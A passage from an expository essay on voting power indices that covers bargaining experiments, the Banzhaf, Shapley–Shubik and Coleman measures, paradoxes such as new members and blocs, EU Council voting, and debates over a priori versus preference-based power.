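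When Frechette and colleagues analysed their results the way political scientists analyse governments, they found apparent support for Gamson's law, even though the comparison between groups had contradicted it. They attribute this mostly to the rule for choosing proposers. People with more votes proposed more often, and proposers earned more, so the rewards for proposing looked like rewards for having more votes. Frechette and colleagues suspect the same happens with real governments, where large parties usually form the coalition.

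Their suspicion is reasonable, but it can explain only part of the evidence. If proposing were what mattered, formateurs would get clearly more than other parties of the same size, but Laver and colleagues found that they do not, apart from the office of prime minister. Other experiments also fit Gamson's law better. Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton gave their groups at most five rounds to agree and found that partners' shares were either proportional to votes or more equal than that.

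*The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) reports a different kind of experiment, in which a new voter joins a group. In groups of three or four, 160 students at the University of Nottingham divided 120 points under one of three rules. Two of the rules gave one student three votes and two students two votes each, with a quota of five under one rule and four under the other. The third rule kept these votes, added a fourth student with one vote, and set the quota at five. Each student played ten times, with changing partners and roles, and earned real money for points.

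The table compares three predictions of average earnings. The first divides the points among all the members in proportion to their votes, and the second multiplies φ by 120. Drouvelis and colleagues calculated the third from a version of the Baron–Ferejohn model.

| Rule | In proportion to votes | Shapley–Shubik index (φ) | Baron–Ferejohn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 51, 34, 34 | 80, 20, 20 | 118, 1, 1 |
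| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 51, 34, 34 | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 45, 30, 30, 15 | 50, 30, 30, 10 | 45, 30, 30, 15 |

A new member should leave less for everyone else if earnings depend on votes, but some of the original members should gain if earnings depend on decisiveness, which is known as the paradox of new members. With a quota of five, the student with three votes has a veto until the fourth member joins, so the two students with two votes each should earn more afterwards. The student with three votes should earn more in the enlarged group than in the three-member group with a quota of four.

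Drouvelis and colleagues found that average earnings rose, as the paradox implies. This is good evidence against the idea that earnings are simply divided by votes, which predicts a fall in both comparisons. It does not show that φ is the right measure, because the Baron–Ferejohn model also predicts a rise in both comparisons. φ and the model differ most when one student has a veto, where φ predicts 20 points for each of the others and the model predicts almost nothing for them.

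The result also does not depend on choosing proposers at random. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2008) ran an experiment in which anyone could make or amend a proposal at any time, as in most real negotiations. The paradox appeared again, although the results differed in other ways.

The experiments show that people can recognise and use decisiveness even when it does not match the number of votes each person holds. The prize was money, everyone knew the rule, and nobody had supporters to satisfy or policies to defend. Coalition negotiators work under very different conditions, which may explain why votes matter more to them.

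### Shareholders

Some companies issue two kinds of shares that pay the same dividends, only one of which carries a vote. The difference in price is what investors will pay for the vote. It is a poor test of power, because all voting shares trade at the same price, whoever owns them. In the company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1], B's votes would be worth 49 times as much as C's on the stock exchange.

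The price may also be a poor measure of what a vote can do. A needs only one more vote for complete control, and may get it very cheaply if B and C compete to sell. The price would then be low only because there were two possible sellers. If several buyers were fighting for control, the price might be high, but that wouldn't show which of the existing shareholders was powerful.

Evidence about who controls a company bears more directly on power as influence, but the list of shareholders may be misleading. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of measuring control in networks, including indices that measure the chance of being decisive, and points out that chains of ownership can give shareholders far more influence than their direct stakes suggest. If shareholder A were itself a company and B owned most of it, B would control 99 of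 the 100 votes and could decide everything. The Penrose measure, applied to the original list of shareholders, would still give B no more power than C. To test an index on real companies, a researcher first has to find out who controls each block of votes.

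## Relative power, absolute power and the paradoxes

The Banzhaf index, β (beta), is one voter's share of all the voters' Penrose measures added together:

β = ψ / (the sum of everybody's ψ).

In the company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1], β is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. Dividing by the sum keeps the proportions between the shareholders but loses the sum itself. We can still use β to compare A with B under one rule, but comparing a voter's β under two rules can be misleading because the sum differs from rule to rule.

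In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, the rule is [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], so the first three voters must all vote yes for a proposal to pass, and the fourth is a dummy. The first voter has a ψ of 1/4 and a β of 1/3. If the fourth voter is given one vote and the quota stays the same, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. The first voter is then decisive whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes, which raises ψ to 3/8. But β falls to 1/4, because four equal voters now share the total instead of three. Someone who read β as an amount of power would conclude that the first voter had lost power, although that voter is now decisive 50% more often.

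It is just as easy to mistake a rise in relative power (β) for a rise in absolute power (ψ). When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's β in the Council of Ministers rose from 0.041 to 0.046, but its ψ fell from 0.0508 to 0.0498. All ten existing members became less likely to be decisive, but Ireland and Denmark lost less than the rest.

Banzhaf compared one voter's power with another's but never proposed rescaling the powers into an index. His followers did, and Felsenthal and Machover do not know who was first. Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that the rescaling was "not as innocent as it seems", but most people who used the index ignored the warning.

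### Chances that overlap

Adding up voters' chances of being decisive is also a mistake, because they are probabilities of events that can happen at the same time. A division in which both France and Germany are decisive, for example, counts twice in the sum. In the Council of 1958, ψ was 0.3125 each for France and Germany and 0.1875 for Belgium, which makes 0.8125 in total. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if these three countries had agreed always to vote together, as one voter with ten votes, the bloc's ψ would have been 0.75.

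A bloc can also have more power than the sum of its members' separate powers. When three voters must all agree, each has a ψ of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If they form a bloc, the bloc is a dictator with a ψ of 1.

A two-voter bloc's chance of being decisive always equals the sum of its members' separate chances. With everyone else's vote fixed, B and C can switch from no to yes in two orders, which makes four single steps. If switching both votes changes the outcome, exactly one step in each order changes it, so two of the four steps do. Each voter is equally likely to face a yes or a no from the other, so the sum of their chances is half the number of steps that change the outcome, or 1 in this case. If switching both votes doesn't change the outcome, the sum is 0. In both cases, the sum equals the bloc's own chance.

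### What a single figure hides

Coleman used three quantities where Banzhaf used one. Let n be the number of voters and w the number of winning coalitions, and let d be the number of winning coalitions in which a given member is decisive. Then

the body's power to act = w / 2ⁿ

the member's power to prevent action = d / w

the member's power to initiate action = d / (2ⁿ − w).

The same d appears in both of the member's formulas because decisive divisions come in pairs, one that passes the proposal and one that defeats it.

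The table applies the formulas to the company with its usual quota of 51 and with a quota of 50, which lets A pass proposals alone.

| | Quota 51 | Quota 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's power to act | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| A's power to prevent action | 1 | 3/5 |
| A's power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1 |
| B's or C's power to prevent action | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| B's or C's power to initiate action | 1/5 | 1/3 |
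| ψ for A, and for B or C | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |

A has a veto under one rule and can force a decision under the other, but ψ, β and φ each have the same value under both rules. Felsenthal and Machover show that ψ is twice the product of the body's power to act and the member's power to prevent action, so neither factor can be worked out from ψ alone.

The distinction matters in the Council, where a government may care more about stopping unwelcome measures than about passing its own. Under the 1958 rule, 14 of the 64 possible divisions passed a measure. France was decisive in 10 of those 14 but in only 10 of the 50 that failed, so its power to prevent action was 71 percent and its power to initiate action was 20 percent. Rescaling either of Coleman's measures so that the members' values add up to 1 gives β. This rescaling removed what was new in Coleman's work, and many readers wrongly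 concluded that he had only repeated Banzhaf's.

### Gaining a vote and losing a share

From the 1970s onwards, researchers collected cases in which a power index changes in a direction that looks absurd. They call these cases paradoxes, and they use "postulate" for the condition that a paradox violates. A paradox discredits the index if any sensible measure should satisfy the postulate, but otherwise it may be a surprising fact about voting.

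The most damaging case against the Banzhaf index involves a voter who takes over another's vote. If the largest voter under the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] takes over a small member's vote, the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1].

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ψ of the largest voter | 33/64 | 34/64 |
| ψ of the voter with 5 votes | 31/64 | 30/64 |
| ψ of each voter with 1 vote | 1/64 | 2/64 |
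| Sum of everybody's ψ | 69/64 | 72/64 |
| β of the largest voter | 33/69 = 11/23 | 34/72 = 17/36 |

The largest voter's β falls from 0.478 to 0.472. In *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (1995) proposed new conditions for indices of relative power. They thought this bloc paradox disqualified β, since nobody can become weaker by controlling an extra vote, and that φ was the only reasonable index left. Three years later they changed their minds. The table shows why: the largest voter does become more powerful, by exactly the 1/64 that the absorbed member used to have, but its β falls because each remaining small voter's chance of being decisive doubles. A small voter is decisive only when the largest voter and all the other small voters vote yes and the voter with five votes votes no, and now one fewer small voter has to agree.

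β fails this test, while ψ and φ pass it. The fall in β correctly shows that the voter's share of total power has shrunk, but it is a mistake to read it as a loss of power. ψ always passes because a voter who can change the outcome with one vote can still do so with two.

Reversing the same example gives the donation paradox. If the voter with seven votes gives one to a voter who has none, the donor's β rises from 17/36 to 11/23, although its ψ falls. According to *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), the Banzhaf and Johnston indices show both the bloc and donation paradoxes, but the Shapley–Shubik index shows neither.

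When several voters give votes away at once, a donor can gain power. Suppose three parties have 40, 51 and 9 percent of the votes under simple majority, so that the first is a dummy. If the first party then gives one point to the third and the second party gives it two, they have 39, 49 and 12, and the first party's ψ rises from 0 to 1/2. This gain is due entirely to the second party's donation. Earlier writers called this the paradox of redistribution, but Felsenthal and Machover are right that only a single donation tests a measure.

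### New members

A new member can increase some existing members' power instead of diluting it, as Steven Brams and Paul Affuso showed in 1976. In their best-known example, Luxembourg's share of the Council's votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in 1973, but its voting power ψ rose from zero to 0.0195. The example doesn't isolate the effect of adding members, because the Community changed the old members' weights at the same time.

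The accession of Greece in 1981 is a clearer example. The old members kept their weights, Greece received five votes, and the quota rose from 41 to 45. Luxembourg still had two votes, now 3.2 percent of the total, yet its ψ rose to 0.0508. Before Greece joined, Luxembourg was decisive only if the others' yes votes totaled 39 or 40. No combination gave 39, and five gave 40. Afterwards the others' yes votes had to total 43, which 26 combinations gave. Denmark and Ireland, with three votes each, now had the same ψ as Luxembourg.

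The effect can also occur in the company. C is a dummy when the quota is 52. If a new shareholder D joins with one vote, A, C and D together can reach that quota, and C's ψ rises from 0 to 1/8.

Every measure based on decisiveness shows this paradox, and none should avoid it, because C really can do something it could not do before. Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, in which some members earned more after a newcomer joined, suggests that people can use such a change to their advantage. Newcomers bring votes that an old member can combine with its own, so it is a mistake to expect them only to take power away.

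Future enlargements of the European Union could have similar effects. Under the Council's present rule, a proposal needs the support of at least 55 percent of the member states (currently 15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the population. At least four members must oppose a proposal to block it. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) calculates β and φ for the present Union and two larger ones. It leaves out the condition about four opponents because that condition affects almost no coalitions.

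In the first enlargement, six Western Balkan countries join. The number of governments needed rises from 15 to 19, while the population grows by only 3.9 percent. A small state counts as much as Germany towards this number, so the smallest members' shares of power rise and the largest members' fall. Montenegro would enter with a β of 1.80 percent, slightly above the current β of Malta, a country of similar size. In the second enlargement, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia join as well. This adds many more people but raises the number of governments needed only to 20, and every present member's share falls below its current level. The table gives percentages.

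| | β, 27 members | β, 36 members | φ, 27 members | φ, 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.21 | 10.08 | 18.14 | 15.62 |
| France | 10.08 | 8.29 | 13.60 | 11.82 |
| Italy | 8.77 | 7.19 | 11.48 | 9.98 |
| Poland | 6.21 | 4.91 | 6.64 | 6.10 |
| Ukraine | – | 5.40 | – | 6.78 |

Kovács and colleagues describe the smallest states as winners of the first enlargement, but these are gains in share of power, since β and φ each add up to 100 percent across all members. Ireland's share rose in 1986 even though it became slightly less likely to be decisive. Finding out whether Malta would change more outcomes in a Union of 33 would require calculating ψ, its chance of being decisive.

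The same caution applies to their figures for alliances. France and Germany now have a combined β of 22.29 percent, but if they always voted together, their bloc would have only 18.35 percent. Brams called this kind of result the paradox of size, because he expected a bloc to have at least as much power as its parts. The pair would lose nothing in ψ by voting together, since a two-voter bloc's chance of being decisive equals the sum of its members' separate chances. Its share would fall only because the other 25 members' chances would add up to more than before. The pair's φ would rise from 31.74 to 41.09 percent.

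### Quarrels

Brams also considered what happens when two voters refuse to join the same winning coalition. If B and C quarrel, the company's coalition of all three shareholders can no longer form, which leaves only A with B and A with C. A could previously break three winning coalitions by leaving and can now break two, while B and C can still break one each. A's β therefore falls from 3/5 to 1/2, while B's and C's each rise from 1/5 to 1/4.

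In 1975, Brams concluded from cases like this that voters can have a reason to quarrel. Barry called the conclusion "manifestly absurd" and thought it ruled out the indices. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, reply that a voter's share of power depends on how much power everyone else has, so two voters can raise their shares by hurting others more than themselves. In the company, B and C can break no more coalitions than before, and their shares rise only because A can break one fewer.

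Crossing out coalitions is a poor way to represent a quarrel in any case. After the change, a proposal that A and B support passes, but it fails if C supports it too, and no sensible voting rule works like that. Abizadeh and Vetta suggest a model in which people first vote and then have to hand in their votes together with others on the same side. Two voters who have quarrelled may fail to do this, so their agreement has less effect. Abizadeh and Vetta distinguish twelve kinds of quarrel. They think the fairest test uses a mild one that affects yes and no votes alike, and both ψ and φ pass that test.

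Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, object that quarrels and alliances change how people vote, not the voting rule. When quarrels and alliances are modelled this way, a voter's chance of getting its way and its chance of being decisive can move in opposite directions. Suppose three voters decide by majority. The probability that voters 1 and 3 vote yes and voter 2 votes no is 9/16, and each of the other seven combinations of votes has probability 1/16. Voter 1 is decisive with probability 3/4 and gets its way with probability 7/8. If voter 2 copies voter 1 instead, voter 1 always gets its way, but its chance of being decisive drops to 1/4.

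Laruelle and Valenciano see no paradox in this, and there is none in the arithmetic. If voter 2 merely happens to agree with voter 1, voter 1 has become luckier. But if voter 2 would always follow voter 1's lead, voter 1 controls every outcome. The drop to 1/4 is then misleading, because the calculation changes voter 1's vote while holding voter 2's fixed, when voter 2's vote would change too. It is better to treat a voter and an obedient ally as a bloc.

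### A second chamber and a veto

The bicameral paradox is a more serious problem for φ. Suppose proposals passed by one chamber must also pass a second chamber that shares no members with the first. Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker argued in 1998 that this should not change the relative power of two members of the first chamber, since both face the same extra hurdle.

Suppose the company gets a second chamber with just one member, a regulator D, who must also approve its decisions. Each shareholder is then decisive half as often, because D approves only half the time. ψ falls from 3/4 to 3/8 for A and from 1/4 to 1/8 for B, so A's ψ is still three times B's. But φ falls from 2/3 to 5/12 for A and from 1/6 to 1/12 for B, so the ratio of A's φ to B's rises from four to five. Under some rules, adding a chamber even reverses the order in which φ ranks two voters.

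Whether this is a defect depends on the interpretation of φ. In Straffin's model, all voters share the same chance of voting yes on a given proposal, so D's approval suggests that the proposal is popular. A's veto matters most on popular proposals, so A's advantage over B should grow. This is reasonable if voters judge proposals by a common standard, but it is hard to defend for a measure that is supposed to depend on the rule alone, because nothing in the rule connects D's opinions with the shareholders'. Felsenthal and Machover also see it as a reason to doubt that φ is a reasonable measure even of a share in a prize.

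φ does better in some of the tests in Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, which concern voters with a veto. They propose five postulates. ψ fails four of them and φ fails two, while a recursive measure of their own, which also credits voters who help without being decisive, passes all five.

Two postulates limit the power of blocs. Under the stronger one, a bloc that contains a veto holder should not have more power than the sum of its members' separate powers. The weaker one requires this only when every member has a veto. ψ fails even the weaker postulate, because three voters under unanimity have a total power of 3/4 separately but 1 as a bloc. φ satisfies the weaker postulate but fails the stronger one in the company, where A and B have a total power of 5/6 separately but would form a dictator, with power 1, if they combined.

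Abizadeh and Vetta argue that blocs usually gain less from each extra member, and that a veto strengthens this tendency because a veto holder can defeat a proposal alone. But the three voters under the unanimity rule do gain something by combining. As a bloc they can pass any proposal they like, whereas each of them alone would need the consent of the other two. Abizadeh and Vetta use this same example to explain why a bloc's power may in general exceed the sum of its parts. It is not clear why the same increase should be unreasonable because all three voters have vetoes.

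Another pair of conditions sets a minimum for a veto holder's power. If a group can pass a proposal by itself, any veto holder in it should have at least a dictator's power divided by the size of the group. Again, the weaker version applies only if every member of the group has a veto. φ satisfies both conditions and ψ fails both. With ten voters under unanimity, the minimum is 1/10, but ψ gives each voter only 1/512.

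That figure does look far too small for a voter who can block any proposal. Coleman's measures explain why it is so low. Each of the ten has a power to prevent action of 1 and a power to initiate action of 1/1023. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, almost every proposal would fail without any particular voter's veto, so that veto rarely changes the outcome. The low ψ correctly measures how often one vote is decisive, but it would be a bad guide to how much a government loses by surrendering its veto. Requiring a figure of 1/10 means assuming that the ten voters divide a dictator's power among them, as they would divide a prize.

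The last postulate resembles the bicameral one. Adding a veto holder should not change the other voters' relative power to help pass proposals, and adding someone who can pass proposals alone should not change the other voters' relative power to help defeat them. ψ meets this postulate, but φ does not.

### Whether the tests can choose a measure

No familiar index passes every test, so *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* concludes that immunity to paradoxes cannot settle which one to use. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) argue that postulates should only rule out bad measures, and that the choice among the rest must depend on an argument about what power means.

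Laruelle and Valenciano doubt that most postulates can show that a measure captures power. They proved that decisiveness and success both pass the donation and bloc tests however people vote. But success is not a measure of power, since even a dummy, whose vote never affects the outcome, can get the result it voted for by luck. A measure can therefore pass both tests without capturing power.

A measure that fails a test may not be faulty either. One widely accepted postulate says that a voter should have at least as much power as anyone with fewer votes. ψ and φ both satisfy it, but an accurate measure of power in a real parliament may violate it. In Laruelle and Valenciano's example, three small left-wing parties have one vote each, a large right-wing party has two, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If the left-wing parties always vote together and against the right, each of them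 is decisive in every division, while the large party is never decisive and always loses.

Laruelle and Valenciano make one exception for the bicameral postulate, which does distinguish between measures. They show that decisiveness satisfies it whenever the two chambers vote independently of each other and each has some chance of passing a proposal. ψ assumes that kind of independence but Straffin's version of φ does not, so even this postulate is a reason to prefer ψ only if independence is the right assumption.

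## Is it right to treat all voting patterns as equally likely?

The Penrose measure treats every division as equally likely only because the voting rule alone gives no reason to expect one more than another, and nobody in the field thinks governments or shareholders actually vote at random. Philosophers call this step from ignorance to equal probabilities the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason. Many people distrust the principle, which goes back at least to Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 book on probability.

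### What ignorance can justify

Albert (2003) rejected the Penrose measure in *The Voting Power Approach* because it relies on this principle, which he thought critics had demolished long ago. Their main complaint is that the principle can give the same event two different probabilities. Suppose all we know about a square room is that its sides are between 1 and 3 metres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 2 metres is one half. But if every area between 1 and 9 square metres is equally likely, the chance that the area is below 4, which means the sides are shorter than 2 metres, is only three-eighths.

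Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in a reply also called *The voting power approach*, accept that the principle fails for continuous quantities such as length. They consider it safe for a finite list of distinct, indivisible cases, and a voting rule provides such a list. The company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1], for example, has exactly eight divisions.

Albert had anticipated this to some extent. He pointed out that we could apply the principle to the number of yes votes instead, and treat every total as equally likely. For three voters, the two approaches give these probabilities:

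| Yes votes | Divisions with this total | If all divisions are equally likely | If all totals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Felsenthal and Machover answer with an example of 20 voters. Albert's alternative treats the 21 possible totals of yes votes as equally likely, so a unanimous yes is as likely as a tie. But 20 voters can produce a unanimous yes in only one way and a tie in 184,756 ways. Felsenthal and Machover think that no one without information about the voters would bet on both outcomes at the same odds.

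This argument assumes that the bettor should count divisions, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that 19 of the 20 voters have voted yes. If all divisions are equally likely, the last voter is still as likely to vote no as yes. If all totals are equally likely, and so are all divisions with the same total, the chance of another yes is 20/21. A bettor who knew nothing about the voters beforehand would surely have learned something from the first 19 votes. Treating all divisions as equally likely rules this out, because it assumes that one person's vote is never evidence about another's.

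Albert's alternative leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. In the company, B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no. The two divisions where this happens have a probability of 1/8 each on the first approach and 1/12 each on the second. B's chance of being decisive is therefore 1/4 on the first approach, which is its Penrose measure ψ, and 1/6 on the second, which is its Shapley–Shubik index φ. Straffin's model also makes each total number of yes votes equally likely when all voters share an unknown chance of voting yes. Albert's question is therefore whether someone who knows nothing about how the voters will vote should use the Penrose measure or the Shapley–Shubik index.

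Felsenthal and Machover also appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what we know. But its result also depends on which cases we list, and if we list the 21 totals, it makes them equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover mention that physicists use the principle in statistical mechanics, but Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, point out that both assumptions about voters have counterparts in physics. Equally likely divisions correspond to Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics, and equally likely totals to Bose–Einstein statistics, which describe photons. Unlike photons, voters can be told apart, so the divisions are distinct cases, but that does not make them equally likely.

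The principle of indifference therefore does not establish the assumption. A better defence is that the assumption is a neutral standard, since it makes each voter as likely to vote yes as no, and any two voters as likely to agree as to disagree. Someone comparing voting rules may reasonably use such a standard without claiming that it describes what a person who knows nothing about the voters ought to believe.

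Some important results do not depend on the assumption that all voting patterns are equally likely. Luxembourg had no power under the main rule of 1958 whatever the probabilities were, because it was not decisive in any division. B and C are equally powerful under any assumption that treats the shareholders alike. The assumption matters much more for the size of a difference in power, such as whether a permanent member of the Security Council is 10 or 105 times as powerful as an elected one.

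Albert's other complaint was that the theory makes no testable claims about the world, so political scientists can ignore it and its users should not talk of "measuring" anything. The objection to "measuring" is hard to take seriously, since mathematicians have measured things without experiments since Archimedes wrote *On the Measurement of the Circle*. Felsenthal and Machover also used the theory to make a prediction. They had calculated that the Treaty of Nice, which set the voting rule for an EU Council of 27 governments, would sharply reduce the proportion of divisions in which a proposal passes, so they predicted that the Council would tend to get stuck unless it lowered the quota.

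This is a testable prediction, but the calculation alone does not support it. Governments usually amend a proposal until enough of them accept it, so we can infer little about how many laws a council will adopt from the share of coin-toss divisions that pass. At most, that share suggests how much governments will have to negotiate. *The utility of the voting power approach* makes the more modest claim that analysing the outcomes a voting system can produce reveals facts about the system that are not otherwise obvious. Luxembourg's lack of power is one such fact, and political scientists would be unwise to ignore it.

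### Preferences and procedure in the European Union

The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis raised a more practical objection in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). They argued that power indices either ignore what the EU's governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that no index can capture the EU's procedures for making laws, especially the power to set the agenda. They made the case again in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, a rejoinder in the same issue of the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, and in *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (2001).

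One of Garrett and Tsebelis's arguments confuses relative and absolute power. They considered four Mediterranean governments in the Council of 15, whose Banzhaf indices, which measure relative power, added up to 0.322. If the four had voted as a bloc, the bloc's index would have been only 0.247, so Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. But Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the bloc's chance of being decisive would have been 0.355, compared with a total of 0.325 for the four governments separately.

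The complaint about preferences is more serious. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the designers of a voting rule should set aside countries' current preferences and work behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". Governments and their alliances change. Britain and Spain might be at opposite extremes on fishing and close together on the next issue, so a rule that suited one year's preferences could soon become unfair. Giving France and Italy the same number of votes in the Council did not give them the same actual influence, and nobody expected it to. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without making them equally successful.

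This is a good reason to leave out preferences that are likely to change, but a weaker one for leaving out lasting divisions. Suppose a council of five decides by simple majority, with three members from one community and two from another. Each has a ψ of 3/8. But if the larger community always votes as a bloc, the two members from the smaller one are never decisive. A designer who ignored the division would see five equal members, although the smaller community might need a veto or some other protection. The veil should therefore hide which side will be in the majority on a passing issue, but not a conflict that everybody expects to last.

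Including preferences is difficult. Garrett and Tsebelis wanted to count only coalitions of governments whose positions are next to each other. If seven governments stand in a line from 1 to 7 and a proposal needs five votes, governments 2 to 6 could then form a winning coalition. Felsenthal and Machover object that this rule requires the yes voters to be next to each other but not the no voters, here governments 1 and 7. If each government votes for whichever of the proposal and the status quo is closer to its own position, all the yes voters are on one side of a dividing point and all the no voters are on the other, so the coalition of 2 to 6 could never arise. That coalition makes sense only if governments bargain over who joins, as they might when sharing out a prize.

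*More Reasons* argues that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to the defenders of indices. They represent uncertainty by treating the possible states of the world as equally likely, so their conclusions depend on how they divide the world into states. Albert raised the same problem, and the veil of ignorance does not solve it, because two designers who know nothing about the governments' preferences can still disagree about whether to treat divisions or totals as equally likely.

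As for procedure, Felsenthal and Machover reply that we can build complicated rules out of simpler ones. If a law needs the approval of both the Council and the European Parliament, for example, we can combine their voting rules into one and calculate every voter's chance of being decisive. They add that a Council vote often follows months of negotiation and is then almost a formality. But governments know the voting rule while they negotiate, so a government that could be decisive in the final vote can influence the text beforehand.

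Both points are fair, but a combined rule shows only whose agreement a proposal needs, not who writes it. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) illustrates this with an older EU procedure, in which the European Commission made a proposal that passed only if every government in the Council accepted it. With five governments, this is a unanimity rule for six players, so the usual indices give each player one-sixth of the power.

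Suppose that the possible policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0. The five governments would like policies of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the Commission would like 4. Each player accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The government at 3 therefore accepts anything below 6, and the others accept a wider range. The Commission can propose 4 and get it. If the government at 8 made the proposal instead, it could get almost 6. Every index of decisiveness would still be the same, because the same six players would have to agree.

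Garrett and Tsebelis are right about this. Decisiveness measures a voter's power over whether a given proposal passes, and in many institutions the power to choose the proposal matters more. ψ is therefore an incomplete description of power in the EU, but it can still show how a change in the Council's voting rule affects its member governments.

### Whether power depends on what people want

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt tried to fill this gap in 1999 with the strategic power index. They treat a decision as a game in which players have preferred policies, make proposals and anticipate each other's choices. They then calculate how far the outcome is, on average, from each player's ideal policy and compare this with the average distance for an outsider who has no say:

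strategic power = (outsider's average distance − player's average distance) / outsider's average distance.

A player who always gets their ideal policy has a strategic power of 1, and one who does no better than the outsider has 0. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg apply this to a rule with the same winning coalitions as the company's. They assume that A can make B or C a take-it-or-leave-it offer and always get its ideal policy. A's strategic power is then 1, while B and C each have 0.

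Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler had already objected that B can refuse such an offer even if refusing would be foolish. In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), they concluded more generally that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must not refer to that person's preferences about the outcome.

Napel and Widgrén reply that preferences help to determine what people are able to do. For instance, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with his purchases. They also doubt that a clear boundary separates being unable from being unwilling. Braham and Holler would take into account a phobia that stops someone from using a lift, but not a strong preference for the stairs. Yet a strong dislike can gradually become a phobia.

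Separating a voter's own preferences from everybody else's resolves much of this dispute. Whether B can change the outcome depends on how A and C vote, and therefore on what they want, but not on how B votes. Braham and Holler are therefore right to leave out B's own wishes, and Napel and Widgrén are right that other people's wishes affect what B can do. The Gaddafi example fits this, because his wishes limited his options only through other governments' responses to them. A measure of a posteriori power should include such responses, but a designer who wants to know how much power the rule alone gives each voter can leave them out.

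A different problem with the strategic power index is that it measures success. Napel and Widgrén gave an example with three voters and simple majority voting. The possible policies are −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0, which is also voter 1's ideal. The other two voters are equally likely to prefer any of the three policies. The status quo changes only if they both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of the nine possible cases. Voter 1's average distance from the outcome is 2/9, compared with 4/9 for each of the others, so voter 1 looks the most powerful. But if voter 1 lost its vote and the other two had to agree on any change, the outcome would be the same in all nine cases.

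Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answer that voter 1 is merely lucky, because the example places its ideal policy at the status quo. They would treat every combination of ideal policies and status quo as equally likely, so that luck averages out. This answers the objection, but the index now measures power only when we assume that preferences are random and unrelated, so it no longer includes the actual preferences that critics of ψ wanted to add.

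Felsenthal and Machover show how little may then be left. They assume that the proposal and the status quo are also random and that the set of policies is symmetrical, like equally spaced points on a circle. Let R be a voter's average distance from whichever of the proposal and the status quo it likes less, and let r be its average distance from the one it likes more. By Penrose's identity, the voter gets its way with probability ½(1 + ψ), so its average distance from the outcome is

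½(1 − ψ)R + ½(1 + ψ)r.

For an outsider, ψ is 0 and the average distance is ½(R + r). Putting both into the definition gives

strategic power = ψ × (R − r) / (R + r).

The strategic power index is then the Penrose measure multiplied by a constant. With two possible policies, r is 0 and the two measures are equal. With three equally distant policies, R is 1 and r is 1/3, so each voter's strategic power is half their Penrose measure, ψ.

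Schmidtchen and Steunenberg object that proposals do not arrive at random in their model, because a player chooses them strategically. They are right, and this is the most valuable part of their approach. The rules determine who can make proposals, so a measure of a priori power can include that right without any information about the players' preferences.

### Weighting coalitions by how well they fit together

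Other researchers keep the idea of decisiveness but give more weight to coalitions that are likely to form. In *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) assign each coalition a number for its cohesion, which might depend on how close its members are politically. They calculate a voter's average chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one, weighted by cohesion. If every coalition is equally cohesive, this average equals the ordinary Banzhaf measure, and a second version of the index equals φ. They proved that these are the only formulas that satisfy their conditions, and a computer checked the proofs.

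Their clearest example is the West German parliament elected in 1980, where any two of the three parliamentary groups together had a majority. The liberal FDP governed with the Social Democrats (SPD) until 1982, when it switched to the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). Pitz and Ferraz placed the parties on a left–right scale and moved the FDP to the right for 1982. The table shows φ and their version of it.

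| Party | Seats | φ | With cohesion, before the FDP moved | With cohesion, after it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 226 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.387 |
| SPD | 218 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| FDP | 53 | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.394 |

The SPD loses power without losing a seat, which seems right for a party whose partner is about to leave. But Pitz and Ferraz chose the FDP's positions knowing what it later did, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

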